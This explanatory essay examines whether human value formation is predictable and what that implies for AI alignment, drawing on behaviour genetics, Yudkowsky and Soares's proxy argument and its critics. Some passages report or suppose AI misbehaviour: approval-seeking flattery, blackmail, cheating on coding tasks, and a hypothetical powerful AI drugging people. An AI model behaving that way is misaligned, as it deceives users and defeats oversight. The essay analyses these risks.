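# What it would mean for human value formation to be predictable

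## What it means to predict how a person's values form

Human value formation is the process by which genes, learning and surroundings produce what a particular person lastingly cares about. Psychologists and behaviour geneticists have long studied it, and it is now also disputed among people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the values their makers intend, or at least values that are safe for people. Until recently humans were the only generally intelligent beings whose values anyone could examine, and they remain the only ones with a long history and billions of separate examples, so both sides of the dispute cite them as evidence. One side holds that nobody who knew only what evolution selected for could have foreseen what people would come to care about, and that the makers of a powerful AI are in a similar position. The other side replies that human values grow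 in regular ways out of inborn brain systems and ordinary experience, and that people who understood this process could use a similar one. The two sides often mean different things by "predictable".

In this dispute, a person's values are the things they care about over the long term and act for. Loving one's children counts, as does a commitment to honesty that holds even when lying would be to one's advantage, but wanting a sandwich at noon does not. People's values can differ from what they report. For example, someone may tell a survey that she cares deeply about the environment but never give up anything for its sake. Large collections of data on human values consist mostly of questionnaire answers, so a forecast that matches the data well may predict only how people answer questionnaires.

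Natural selection is the oldest of the causes. Individuals differ, they pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and the variants whose carriers leave more descendants become more common. Roughly speaking, this process favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, either directly by having children or indirectly by helping relatives who carry the same genes. Genes influence values indirectly, by guiding the growth of a brain. The brain includes reward circuitry, inborn systems that mark some experiences as good or bad, such as a sweet taste when a child is hungry, and so steer learning. Lifetime learning, meaning what one brain learns between birth and death, then forms the more specific values. The same inborn response to sugar can lead a child in one town to want honey cake and a child in another to want dates. People also grow up loving particular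 individuals, such as a grandmother, whom their genes could not have specified.

A forecaster could therefore start from natural selection alone or from a newborn child. Starting from natural selection requires predicting both what reward circuitry will evolve and what people will learn with it. A newborn already has the circuitry, so only the learning is left to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a taste for ice cream or for sex with contraception would have been very hard to foresee (as paraphrased in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias). They mean a forecast that starts from natural selection, whereas a parent who expects a daughter to grow up kind is starting from the child.

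### First language as a familiar case

How well we can predict a person's development depends on what we are trying to predict. For example, a newborn will almost certainly come to speak or sign some language. We can predict which language from the child's surroundings, since a baby who grows up among Chinese speakers learns Chinese, whatever language the baby's ancestors spoke. But even the parents could not foresee exactly how that person will talk at forty, including the pet phrases and jokes they will use.

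The linguist Noam Chomsky built a theory around the first two of these facts. *Innateness and Language*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his view that every child begins with an "initial state" that already contains knowledge of certain linguistic rules and constraints. Exposure to other people's speech in childhood turns this state into knowledge of a specific language, such as Chinese or English. Linguists disagree about how much of this knowledge is inborn, but settling the question would help little in predicting which language a child will learn. Someone with a complete theory of the initial state, but no information about the child's surroundings, could predict only that the child will learn one of the possible human languages. Someone who knew that the family lives in Chengdu could make a much sharper prediction, even without a theory of the initial state.

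The near-certain forecast that a child will have a language also depends on the child's surroundings. It holds across a wide range of them, including some poor ones. Deaf children whose parents sign badly can still grow up signing well, and some deaf children have made up signing systems of their own. But a child who meets no language at all in the early years does not grow into an ordinary speaker.

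Values resemble language in some of these ways, but the ease of predicting a child's first language is no evidence that values are just as easy to predict. Everyone around a child speaks the same language aloud all day, and anyone can check within minutes whether the child has learned it. Values are harder to observe, and children reject their parents' religion or politics far more often than their parents' language.

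### One person or a whole population

A life insurer can forecast quite well how many of 100,000 customers will die next year but has very little idea which ones. The insurer relies on a population regularity, a stable fact about how something is distributed in a group. An individual prediction is a forecast about one member of the group that does better than guessing the group's average. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the limits of forecasting, describes the same split in systems with many interacting parts. Researchers can often derive the overall statistical law linking stimulus to response, but they can't predict the size of the response to any single stimulus.

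A forecaster can predict how common a value will be in a population without being able to predict which people are more likely to hold it, and vice versa. If three in ten people in a country are devout in every generation, that share is easy to forecast, but it doesn't help predict which of two neighbours will be devout. If the whole country instead unexpectedly becomes less religious over fifty years, the population forecast fails. But if the children of the most devout parents are still more devout than their classmates, a forecaster could still rank individuals correctly.

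*Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that if natural selection were an engineer trying to make a species that reliably pursues one particular outcome, the variety of human values would count against its method, because engineers want "repeatable, predictable, intended results". Results can have some of these properties without the others. A workshop that makes the same crooked chair every day has repeatable and predictable results that nobody intended. A population with a steady mix of values is predictable as a whole, even though the process that forms those values doesn't repeat itself from one person to the next. The variety of human values is therefore good evidence against repeatability across individuals, but how far it counts against predictability depends on whether anyone can tell beforehand which person will get which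 values.

### Coarse and fine descriptions

"She cares about people" is a coarse description of someone's values. Two people can fit all the same coarse descriptions and still take opposite sides in a war. A fine-grained description of her values would include which people she cares about and how much she would give up for them, such as whether she would turn down a promotion to nurse her father or a cousin, and how much of her income she would give to strangers.

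Whether human values look predictable can depend on how specifically they are described. Someone can make them look predictable by using broad terms, such as wanting the good opinion of others, or unpredictable by choosing a detail, such as queuing overnight for a particular brand of shoe, even though both descriptions fit the same people. A claim about predictability is therefore hard to assess until the claimant has specified which terms the forecast will use, preferably before seeing the outcome.

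### Which surroundings the forecast covers

Many predictions about people are conditional. For example, if a child grows up in certain surroundings, she will probably come to value certain things. Such a prediction can be accurate even when nobody can foresee the surroundings. Someone might know exactly how a child would turn out in each of two countries without knowing which one her parents will move to.

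This is a large part of the difficulty with human values, because people's surroundings consist mostly of other people and their ideas. *Human Values Are Contingent* imagines two observers who watch early apes on the savannah and try to guess what the apes' descendants will care about. The observers would have to foresee not only that the descendants would form societies and argue about morals, but also how those arguments would go, including which ideas would spread and why. Xu and colleagues describe a general version of this problem. In some systems, the parts change their environment, which then affects them in new ways, and this makes the system's behaviour harder to forecast. The same thing happens on a small scale when a bookish girl spends her afternoons in the library and becomes more bookish as a result.

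Conditional forecasts are still useful. A parent or teacher controls some of a child's surroundings, so it helps them to know what will probably follow from a particular action. The forecast's condition must be something that someone can describe, check and bring about.

### What the forecaster knows beforehand

A midwife can forecast that a healthy baby will walk at around one year of age without any theory of muscles or nerves, because she has seen many babies. This is a prediction from past cases, made by someone who has already seen many results of the same process. A prediction from first principles uses knowledge of the process alone, before anyone has seen a mind it has produced. Every confident statement about what people in general care about relies on a huge number of past cases, but the observers on the savannah had no past cases to draw on.

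Research on intelligence test scores, a field close to this one, shows how much a prediction can depend on its source of information. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, the behaviour geneticist Turkheimer compares two ways of forecasting a child's IQ. The parents' own IQ scores account for roughly half of the variation among children. A properly controlled polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many small genetic differences, accounts for about 5% "on a good day". Turkheimer calls this shortfall the prediction gap. He also describes a mechanism gap, which is that researchers know essentially nothing about how genetic differences produce differences in behaviour. The parents' scores thus account for about ten times as much of the variation as the polygenic score, and using them requires no understanding of causes. The comparison favours the parents' scores, though, because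 they also reflect the kind of home the child grows up in. Researchers build the polygenic score from the records of large numbers of people, so it too is a prediction from past cases, and no one can forecast IQ from an understanding of what the genes do.

Explaining a result afterwards is a poor substitute for predicting it. Xu and colleagues point out that researchers can nearly always build a model that accounts for something that has already happened, and they repeat a saying from economics that no theory can predict a crisis but many can explain one. The same problem affects theories of human values, because everyone who theorises about them already knows how they turned out. An account in which reward circuitry and childhood experience lead to parental love may be correct, but the fact that it arrives at the known outcome is only weak evidence for it.

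Some claims that seem contradictory are compatible once all four questions are asked of each. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares predicting a person's behaviour under a wide range of conditions from their DNA to predicting an AI model's conduct from its numbers, to show how little engineers know about the link between the two. The DNA forecast is about as hard as a forecast can be, because it concerns one individual, in fine detail, across many surroundings, from the underlying code alone. "Most children who grow up in affectionate homes will love their families" is a broad claim about a population in stated surroundings, based on countless past cases. It can be obviously true even if the DNA forecast is hopeless.

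### Predictable in principle and predictable in practice

In an old internet forum discussion, one participant claimed that particular human values are side effects of something more basic, and that they change with the environment only so much and in predictable ways. Another asked whether this meant predictable in principle or actually predictable. Could the first participant predict any human's values from the environment, and could anyone specify that environment easily and compactly? The first participant replied that values were mathematically predictable but hard to work out without feeding the same input to a faster-running copy of the person, or alternatively that they were predictable within ranges, under some general rule. The second participant had also asked for an example, but the reply didn't give one.

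That answer makes two different claims. The first is that a perfect copy of a person, living through the same events at higher speed, would arrive at the same values, which would mean that values are the lawful result of causes. This is probably true, apart from some chance events in the brain, but it is equally true of a coin toss. It doesn't let anyone forecast a person's values, because the only way to learn them is to create the copy and see what it comes to value. The second claim, that there is a general rule that gives ranges, is more interesting because it makes a coarse, conditional prediction that other people can test and that could turn out to be false.

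The questioner's demand for a compact description of the environment deserves more attention than it got. Suppose a law could predict a person's adult values perfectly from a record of her childhood. If the law needs every conversation, illness and book in the right order, nobody could use it on a child who is still growing up. If it needs only the country, the decade and the parents' religion, people could use it right away. Earlier events determine the values equally in both cases, but most people would call the values predictable only in the second.

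Xu and colleagues define predictability as the upper limit of prediction accuracy, as distinct from the accuracy that existing methods reach. The further the best current method falls below that limit, the more there is to gain from looking for better ones. In their weather example, farmers need forecasts that are right 80% of the time, and suppose such accuracy is possible only up to ten days ahead. Spending heavily on monthly forecasts for those farmers would then be a waste, however skilled the forecasters. The limit exists because small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they make the forecast unreliable. Xu and colleagues place complex systems in general somewhere between the regularity of a mechanical clock and the randomness of a dice roll.

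The limit also depends on what information one allows. The limit on predicting the weather would be higher with perfect knowledge of the atmosphere than with readings from a few thousand weather stations. For a person's values, the information could be an exact copy of the brain, a genome and a full diary of the childhood, or a questionnaire that the parents filled in. People who say "predictable in principle" tend to have the first in mind, and people who answer "nobody can do it" are usually thinking of something like the last. Poor results with questionnaires do not establish that the limit is low for better information, and a high limit for perfect information does little to help someone who has to make a forecast this year.

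### Measuring how good a forecast is

Two measures make these comparisons exact. Write V for a person's values, or for one aspect of them, and X for whatever the forecaster knows about the person. Suppose first that V is a number, such as a score from 0 to 10 for how much someone cares about tradition. The best forecast, if one wants to keep the squared errors small, is E[V|X], the average score among people for whom X is the same. The share of variance explained is

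R² = Var(E[V|X]) / Var(V)

where Var, the variance, is the average squared distance from the mean. The bottom of the fraction measures how much people differ. The top measures how much the forecasts differ from one person to another. If X is useless, everyone gets the same forecast, the top is zero and R² is 0. If X settles the matter completely, the forecasts differ exactly as much as the people do and R² is 1. Written this way R² is a ceiling for anyone who has only X to go on, and a particular formula may fall short of it. Twin researchers and survey researchers who put a figure on how well something predicts one person's values usually report a share of this kind.

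An R² can make predictions sound more accurate than they are, because the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the unexplained variance. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, an R² of 0.25 reduces the typical error by about 13%, an R² of 0.5 reduces it by about 29%, and an R² of 0.75 halves it.

The other measure is entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits and works for categories as well as for numbers. If V has several possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

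H(V) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a two-headed coin has zero. H(V|X) is the average uncertainty about V that remains once the forecaster knows X.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 990 care about their families and 10 do not. A forecaster who has never met any of them can predict that each person cares about their family and be right 99% of the time. The uncertainty about any one person is only 0.08 bits. But the forecast is the same for everyone, so it does not distinguish one person from another, and its R² is exactly 0.

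The forecaster might then use a questionnaire that flags 59 of the 1,000 people as possible exceptions. Nine of the ten real exceptions are among the 59, along with 50 people who do care about their families. A forecaster who treated only the flagged people as exceptions would misjudge 51 people and be right 94.9% of the time, which is worse than the blanket forecast. But the questionnaire does provide information about individuals, which accuracy alone doesn't show. A flagged person has a 15% chance of being an exception, while for the others the chance is about one in 941. The remaining uncertainty falls from 0.08 bits to 0.05, and R² rises from 0 to about 0.13. To judge a report that a method predicts people's values with 99% accuracy, one needs to know how accurate it would be to make the same forecast for everyone.

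Each of the 1,000 townspeople also supports one of sixteen equally popular charitable causes. The uncertainty about a person's cause is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, the same as four coin tosses, and a forecaster with no further information guesses right about 6% of the time. The forecaster is right 99% of the time about the same people's family feeling, so how predictable their values are depends on which values the question is about.

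Entropy also gives a precise sense to the idea that coarse forecasts are easier. Let c be any rule that throws away detail, so that c(V) is a coarse summary of V. Then, whatever the forecaster knows,

H(c(V)|X) ≤ H(V|X)

Learning V is the same as learning the summary first and then the details, so the uncertainty about V equals the uncertainty about the summary plus the uncertainty about the details once the summary is known. The second part cannot be negative, so the summary is never more uncertain than V. In the town, suppose the sixteen causes fall into four fields (health, schooling, animals and the arts), each with four possible places to help. The uncertainty is 2 bits about the field and 4 bits about the exact cause. If a person's upbringing reveals only the field, a forecaster will name the right field every time and the right cause one time in four.

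Some coarse forecasts can therefore succeed without any knowledge of people, because a vague enough forecast, such as "she will value something", is certain to be correct. Anyone who offers a correct coarse forecast as proof of understanding how values form has to show that the forecast could have been wrong.

The inequality concerns the amount of uncertainty left over. It does not imply that a forecaster will explain a larger share of the coarse description than of the fine one. Suppose a person's upbringing reveals where she will want to help but nothing about the field. Knowing her upbringing then removes half of the uncertainty about her exact cause, 2 of the 4 bits, but none of the 2 bits about her field. For example, a family may pass on the habit of giving to whatever is closest to home without influencing whether the money goes to a clinic or a choir.

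### The norm of reaction

These figures each describe a particular group of people in particular surroundings. The population geneticist Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, gave the standard account of why they may not hold elsewhere. His account centers on the norm of reaction, a table or graph showing the trait each genotype will produce in each environment. On a graph with the environment along the bottom and the trait up the side, each genotype is a line. *Genes, Environment, & The Norm of Reaction*, a teaching page from Memorial University in Newfoundland, explains how to read the slope. A forecaster needs only the genotype if the line is nearly flat, because the trait then stays within narrow limits in any of the environments, but needs to know the environment too if the line is steep.

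When different genotypes have lines of different shapes, a researcher's conclusions about genotype depend on which surroundings are sampled. Suppose there are two genotypes, A and B, and a score for how much a person values adventure. In quiet villages, people with genotype A score 3 and people with genotype B score 5. In busy ports, A scores 8 and B scores 6. A researcher who studies only villages, with equal numbers of each genotype, will find that genotype explains all of the variance, an R² of 1, and will conclude that B is the genotype for adventurous people. A second researcher, who studies only ports, will also find that genotype explains all of the variance, but will conclude that A is the adventurous genotype. A third, who pools villages and ports in equal numbers, will find that both genotypes average 5.5, so genotype alone explains none of the variance. Surroundings explain 69%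 of the variance in the pooled group, and the combination of genotype and surroundings explains the remaining 31%. All three researchers calculate correctly, and the genotypes and their lines are the same throughout.

Lewontin calls the analysis of variance "local" for this reason. Its results depend on which genotypes and environments are common in the population studied. They can even mislead someone who only wants to know what would happen if everybody had the same surroundings. People will differ more than before if the lines lie far apart in the chosen surroundings, even though a source of difference has been removed. The results can also mislead when the lines are parallel. *Norm of Reaction*, another of the Memorial University pages, describes a case where heritability (the share of the differences within a population that goes with genetic differences) is close to 1.0 in each of two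 environments, but the figure from one environment can't be used to predict the level of the trait in the other.

When causes interact, it may be impossible to say how much each contributed to a result. Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count the bricks to work out each man's share. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to say how much of the wall each man built. The causes of a person's values interact in this second way. It therefore makes no sense to say that 40% of someone's kindness came from her genes, although it can make sense to say that 40% of the differences in kindness within some population are associated with genetic differences.

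Real norms of reaction can look as untidy as the invented one. Lewontin redrew data that Dobzhansky and Spassky published in 1944 on how well fruit-fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 degrees. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature. Most did better at some temperatures than at others, and their lines on the graph crossed repeatedly, so their ranking at 21 degrees was a poor guide to their ranking at 25.5. Lewontin also describes canalisation, in which a trait hardly varies across the environments common in a species' history but varies much more outside them. If some human values are like that, they will look extremely dependable in every society anyone has studied, but that record will offer little guidance about people in unprecedented surroundings.

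Genes can also affect a trait through other people's behaviour. Lewontin describes a possible case in which genes that affect skin colour lead to discrimination in hiring, and therefore to low income. He notes that the standard equation would simply give a heritability for economic success. A forecast of income from genes might then work well until employers stopped discriminating.

Lewontin allows one exception, which is when a change of environment affects every genotype by the same amount. The lines are then parallel, the effects of genes and surroundings add up, and differences measured in one range of environments will hold in the others. Researchers often assume this, and some defend the assumption by saying that they looked for interactions and found only small ones. Lewontin replies that a study confined to a narrow range of environments will usually understate the interactions that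 appear over a wide one. In the invented case, the researcher in the villages would have found no interaction.

Later commentators have mostly built on the argument. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, thought it deserved attention thirty years on because much research and discussion still failed to take in its correct observations. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticized some of Lewontin's best-known examples for blurring the difference between an effect in a statistical table and a factor someone could measure. Taylor thought the examples therefore obscured how hard it is to get from observed differences to their measurable causes. This criticism of the examples does not support applying a figure from one environment to another.

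Turkheimer applies the same reasoning to people today. He writes that heritability describes a trait in a given population, never the trait in general, much as one can ask about the variance of income in the United States in 2025 but not about the variance of income in general. He thinks a person with different genes would probably have a different IQ, but that how a specific set of genes would change it is almost entirely unknown, because the effect depends on a thousand other circumstances that nobody can control.

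Lewontin's argument shows that forecasts about human values can fail when the surroundings change, even if they have a high R² within one society, but it doesn't prove that they do. Some values might have nearly flat lines across every way of life that people have tried, and others might have steep lines that cross. Researchers could find out directly if they could raise copies of the same person in many different societies, but, as Lewontin notes, nobody can test the same human genotype across a range of environments. Instead, they have to rely on twins, adopted children, migrants, and societies that differ greatly from one another, but always in more than one respect.

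## The case that values cannot be predicted from what a mind was selected or trained for

Yudkowsky and Soares call the fourth chapter of their book "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains the argument, starting with squirrels. Squirrels that stored no food often starved in winter, before they could mate in the spring. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over many generations the urge became an inborn compulsion. A squirrel hoards nuts because it wants to hoard them, not in order to leave descendants, and it may not even know that hoarding will give it something to eat later.

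Natural selection could produce an urge to hoard far more easily than it could produce a squirrel that hoards as part of a plan to pass on its genes. Such a planner is possible in principle and might even do better, since the few studies on the subject suggest that real squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide. But it would need a brain that understands how winter, food and mating are connected, and the ancestors of squirrels had to survive winter long before any of them could have had such a brain.

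Yudkowsky and Soares think human tastes developed in the same way. Genes that linked a sweet taste to the existing reward circuitry were more likely to arise than genes that linked reward to an understanding of nutrition, which our ancestors didn't have. Sweetness was a stand-in for nutrition, and nutrition was a stand-in for passing on one's genes. These stand-ins worked well while people's options were limited. Someone who picked the sweetest item from ripe fruit, unripe fruit and leaves would usually also have picked the most nourishing one. Once the options include a drink sweetened with sucralose, which provides no energy, the sweetest item has no food value. Similarly, the desire for sex used to lead to children whether or not anyone wanted them, but with contraception it no longer has to.

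AI Frontiers includes the peacock's tail among the book's examples because it makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch. The tail would have been hard to foresee, but it helps a peacock pass on his genes because peahens prefer males with impressive tails. Contraception clearly works against passing on one's genes, although an observer might have found it easier to foresee than the tail. The argument about AI requires an outcome that is both hard to foresee and different from what the AI was trained for.

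The same argument applies to AI. Developers train AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this strengthens whichever mechanism most easily produces better-scoring behaviour, whether or not the developers intended it. Their example is flattery. If people give good ratings to answers that please them, the ratings fit a drive to help people and a drive to win their approval equally well. The two drives might lead to similar behaviour during training. But in an example from AI Frontiers, an AI with much more power than it had in training might find that the best way to get people to express happiness is to drug them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers are in the position of natural selection, not of an engineer who designs a machine for a purpose.

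Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject this comparison. Natural selection can change only the genome, which doesn't contain what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent changes every number in the network directly. They therefore think gradient descent is more like lifetime learning than evolution. The AI researcher Quintin Pope similarly traces the taste for ice cream to people's experience of eating it. The difference is real and may make the results of training easier to foresee than those of evolution, but it doesn't remove the problem with the ratings. If two drives would earn the same score in every training situation, a developer who has only the score to go by can't tell them apart, even with control over every number in the network.

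### Kindness, curiosity and the end of slavery

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even the values people are proudest of came about by accident. In *Human Values Are Contingent* they offer a guess about the origin of empathy. Our ancestors competed within their groups, and it helped to know who was a friend and who was planning a betrayal. Other brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a brain that worked in much the same way as a neighbour's, and could guess what the neighbour would do by imagining being them. They suggest that this imagining was never fully separate from the imaginer's own feelings, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. In their account, selection favoured good guesses about others, and concern for others was a side effect.

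Other minds could make the same guesses without the side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, and whose feelings for one another depend on exactly how closely they are related. Such aliens might form alliances by explicit agreement and never feel any kinship with a stranger. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a model of people, so it has to learn about them some other way. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the supplement, makes a similar argument about curiosity. A mind unlike ours could notice that information often turns out to be valuable for reasons that weren't obvious beforehand, and seek it out without any passion. A forecaster might correctly predict that a capable mind will model others and gather information, but still not know whether it will care about others or enjoy learning.

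Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their story about empathy is oversimplified, and they cite no experiments to support it. If the story is true, an observer who knew that apes needed to predict one another, and did so by reusing their own brains, might well have guessed that they would also feel some of what other apes felt. So the story supports the claim that nobody could have predicted empathy just from knowing that selection favours fitness, but it does not show that empathy was unpredictable for someone who also knew how ape brains worked.

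Culture makes values even harder to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is the abolition of slavery, which they attribute partly to Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and that all have equal standing in the eyes of Heaven. They suggest that this belief may be connected with how Christianity spread, since Christians who cared about the souls of distant strangers felt obliged to send missionaries, who won converts by persuasion or by force. They would like to think that people would have turned against slavery whatever path their culture had taken, but they read the history as "more fragile than that". They also doubt that anyone has really tested whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without a universalist religion that its members deeply believe in.

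We can't rerun history without Christianity, so the example can't establish that abolition depended on it. Some other movement might have ended slavery earlier or later. The example is better evidence that values are hard to forecast from ideas. Christians kept slaves for many centuries, and some defended slavery from scripture. A forecaster in the year 500 who knew Christian doctrine thoroughly could not have worked out from it whether or when Christians would turn against slavery.

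Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people can't simply "raise the AI like a child", because human culture acted on human brains and would have affected another species differently. They count the variety in human values against natural selection as an engineer, but allow that some of it comes from disagreements about facts. For example, legislators with very different political outlooks agreed to act against leaded petrol once it was clear that the fuel was damaging children's brains. They also guess that a large majority of people alive today would press a button to prevent everyone from dying.

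This guess about the button is a coarse prediction about a population, and it is close to the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares set for AI. They use "alignment is hard" to mean that it is hard to build a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone. They think human value formation usually turns out well by that standard, however much people disagree about other things. This is little comfort if people agree only because they have similar brains. The button is also a much easier test than having the power of a superintelligence.

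### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that nobody can tell what a powerful AI will want, and also that what it wants will almost certainly be bad for people. These two forecasts can sound contradictory. Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, quotes their book's description of an AI's mature preferences as "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

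The claim that values cannot be predicted from what a mind was selected or trained for concerns detailed predictions, made from first principles, about surroundings that differ from those of training. Many successful predictions about people are therefore not evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a person who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest. We can predict very reliably that this person will think so too, but we do so from past cases, and the prediction covers only one value in familiar surroundings.

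The claim that the result will be bad is a coarse prediction, so it can be true even if the details are unpredictable. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can't predict the winning number, but she can be almost certain that it won't be hers. AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" about details from "easy calls" about the overall outcome. They give the example of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, which will beat a human opponent even though nobody can say which moves it will play.

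Yudkowsky and Soares use Stockfish to argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity in a conflict. We can be confident that Stockfish will win because its programmers built it to win. Their forecast about what the AI will want is more like the forecast that a lottery ticket will lose, which we can be confident about because nobody has rigged the draw in the ticket's favour. In both cases, the prediction is that the result will miss a small target.

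That forecast depends on how strongly training favours the target. Suppose an AI could end up with any of a million sets of values, 100 of which would be safe for people. If all the sets are equally likely, the chance of a safe one is 1 in 10,000. But if training makes each safe set 10,000 times as likely as each unsafe one, the chance of a safe one is about 50%. Even then, a forecaster who tried to name the exact set would be wrong at least 99.5% of the time. So we can infer very little about whether an AI's values will be safe from the fact that nobody can predict them exactly.

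Yudkowsky and Soares need separate evidence that training does not favour safe values strongly enough, and human evolution is a large part of what they offer. Hanson objects that, by their reasoning, we should condemn any descendants who change, including human ones. In the discussion of Hanson's review, Vasco Grilo quoted an essay in which Maarten Boudry gives dogs as a counterexample. Breeders select ruthlessly against aggression, and most dogs are meek and friendly. Boudry thinks AI systems are likewise still domesticated, because designers, customers and regulators decide which ones survive.

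Dogs are evidence that selection can hit a coarse target while the breeder remains in charge. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect stand-ins to fail when a mind can remake the world to suit its own tastes, which no dog has ever been able to do. Humans with modern technology come closer, but they are only one species, and nobody bred their ancestors for how they would behave in a world with supermarkets and pharmacies.

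A forecast that an AI will want something strange is also hard to test, because people disagree about what counts as strange. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, also in the supplement, lists cases in which AI models misbehaved, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all distinctly human failings, and that the theory explains data only after the fact. The same behaviour can fit both descriptions unless the two sides agree beforehand on what counts as alien.

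### Bear fat with honey and salt

The ice cream example is easier to test. Yudkowsky used to describe ice cream as having more sugar, fat and salt together than anything our ancestors could have eaten. Someone pointed out in an online discussion that this was wrong. Honey is 82% sugar and animal fat is almost pure fat, so an equal mixture is about 41% sugar and 50% fat, while ice cream is typically about 20% sugar and 10% fat. Yudkowsky conceded this but thought it made the analogy more meaningful, because people's liking for ice cream must then depend on less obvious things, such as its being cold. In the book, aliens who have studied human evolution wrongly predict that people will want raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes.

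Liu (2025) noticed that the example seems to assume the dish tastes bad, and tested this in *I Ate Bear Fat to Prove a Point*. Liu bought a jar of rendered bear fat, since raw fat might contain parasites, and served it with honey, salt flakes, bread and crackers at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers. Liu rated it 6 or 7 out of 10. About ten people came to taste it, and six of them filled in a survey asking how much they enjoyed the snack and how much they enjoyed ice cream. Liu later posted all the scores in a comment.

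| Taster | Bear fat with honey and salt | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10 | 10 |
| Skyler | 10 | 7 |
| Anonymous | 9 | 10 |
| Jenn | 8 | 6 |
| Anonymous | 7 | 9 |
| Eneasz | 7 | 9 |

Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one liked them equally. The average score was 8.5 for both. Six answers that vary this much would be compatible with a true average difference of about two points in either direction, even if the tasters had been a random sample of the public. They weren't a random sample, because, as Liu pointed out, they had all chosen to try bear fat and then stayed to fill in the survey. Liu added that they may have enjoyed the novelty. They were also comparing a carefully prepared snack with ice cream they remembered, which may have been quite ordinary. Yudkowsky suspected that some of the tasters were determined to prove him wrong.

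The survey still shows that some people like the dish, so whether the aliens were wrong depends on what they predicted. They were right if they predicted that people would enjoy sweet, fatty and salty food when they came across it, but wrong if they predicted that bear fat with honey would become a popular treat. Yudkowsky pointed out that supermarkets don't sell it. Liu thinks the book's argument keeps some of its force because knowing what people would enjoy isn't enough to determine what they usually eat. Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, one of the blog's readers, had understood the book to be making only this point.

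"People will like sweet, fatty and salty food" is a real prediction, since it could have been false, but it is coarse and fits maple-glazed bacon as well as ice cream. Several people who discussed the tasting online thought the aliens could have been more precise if they had considered farming. They reasoned that cream and plant sugar were always more likely ingredients than bear fat and honey, because cows give milk year after year and bears are dangerous and hard to keep. Others suspected that this reasoning was hindsight.

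One participant noticed that the explanation from farming creates another difficulty for the analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to become harder to predict as it gains the power to get whatever it wants. But if people eat ice cream mainly because bears are hard to farm, people with more power might eat more bear fat, which would make the aliens' prediction more accurate. The participant still thought the broader argument held, because people who could engineer any food and alter their own taste buds would probably choose something much stranger than either dish.

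### Whether anyone could have foreseen this kind of failure

On 17 January 2026, in the online discussion of Hanson's review, the psychologist Falk Lieder argued that people's liking for ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception was predictable. Any agent with limited abilities needs a way to detect that it has achieved an important subgoal, such as finding nourishing food. We should expect its detectors to check only a few features, imprecisely, and to be best at the distinctions that mattered in the environment where they evolved. Something new that closely resembles the real thing will therefore set them off. Lieder concluded that people should be able to predict many similar failures in AI systems from their training data and environments. They could then prevent the failures, reduce the harm, or keep the systems out of situations where mistakes are likely, much as governments ban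 highly addictive drugs.

Erich Grunewald replied that this works for simple cases but not for more complex ones such as the peacock's tail. He listed poetry, chess, comedy, monasticism, sports, philosophy and effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) as human activities that would have been "essentially impossible to predict" from natural selection under constraints. He accepted that we might learn from Lieder's account that failures of this general kind are very likely, but doubted that it would be of much practical use to someone trying to build a safer AI, since it can't be used to predict many of the specific failures.

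Lieder's account is most convincing as a source of conditional predictions. An observer who knew how the human tongue detects sugar could have predicted that people would enjoy any calorie-free substance that set off the same detector, without knowing whether or when chemists would make sucralose. A prediction like this is much harder to find for monasticism. Monks and nuns give up sex and often good food, both of which the inborn detectors reward. To foresee monasteries, the observer would have had to predict religions and what they would require of their followers.

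Lieder later apologised for mistaking Hanson's paraphrase of the book for a quotation. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument much, because the book's own wording is just as strong. In one passage Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the link between what developers train an AI for and what it ends up caring about as "unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle".

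Hindsight is a more serious problem for Lieder, who already knew about sucralose when explaining why it was predictable. But Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention a forecast that came before the outcome. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* they write that AI models are learning to do whatever makes people press the thumbs-up button instead of what is actually good for them, "just as theory has predicted for decades". If that is right, theorists predicted which stand-in an AI would learn, though not how any particular model would win approval. Developers can use such a forecast to test a model for flattery before they release it, but it doesn't help them with a drive that nobody has thought of, the AI equivalent of Grunewald's monks.

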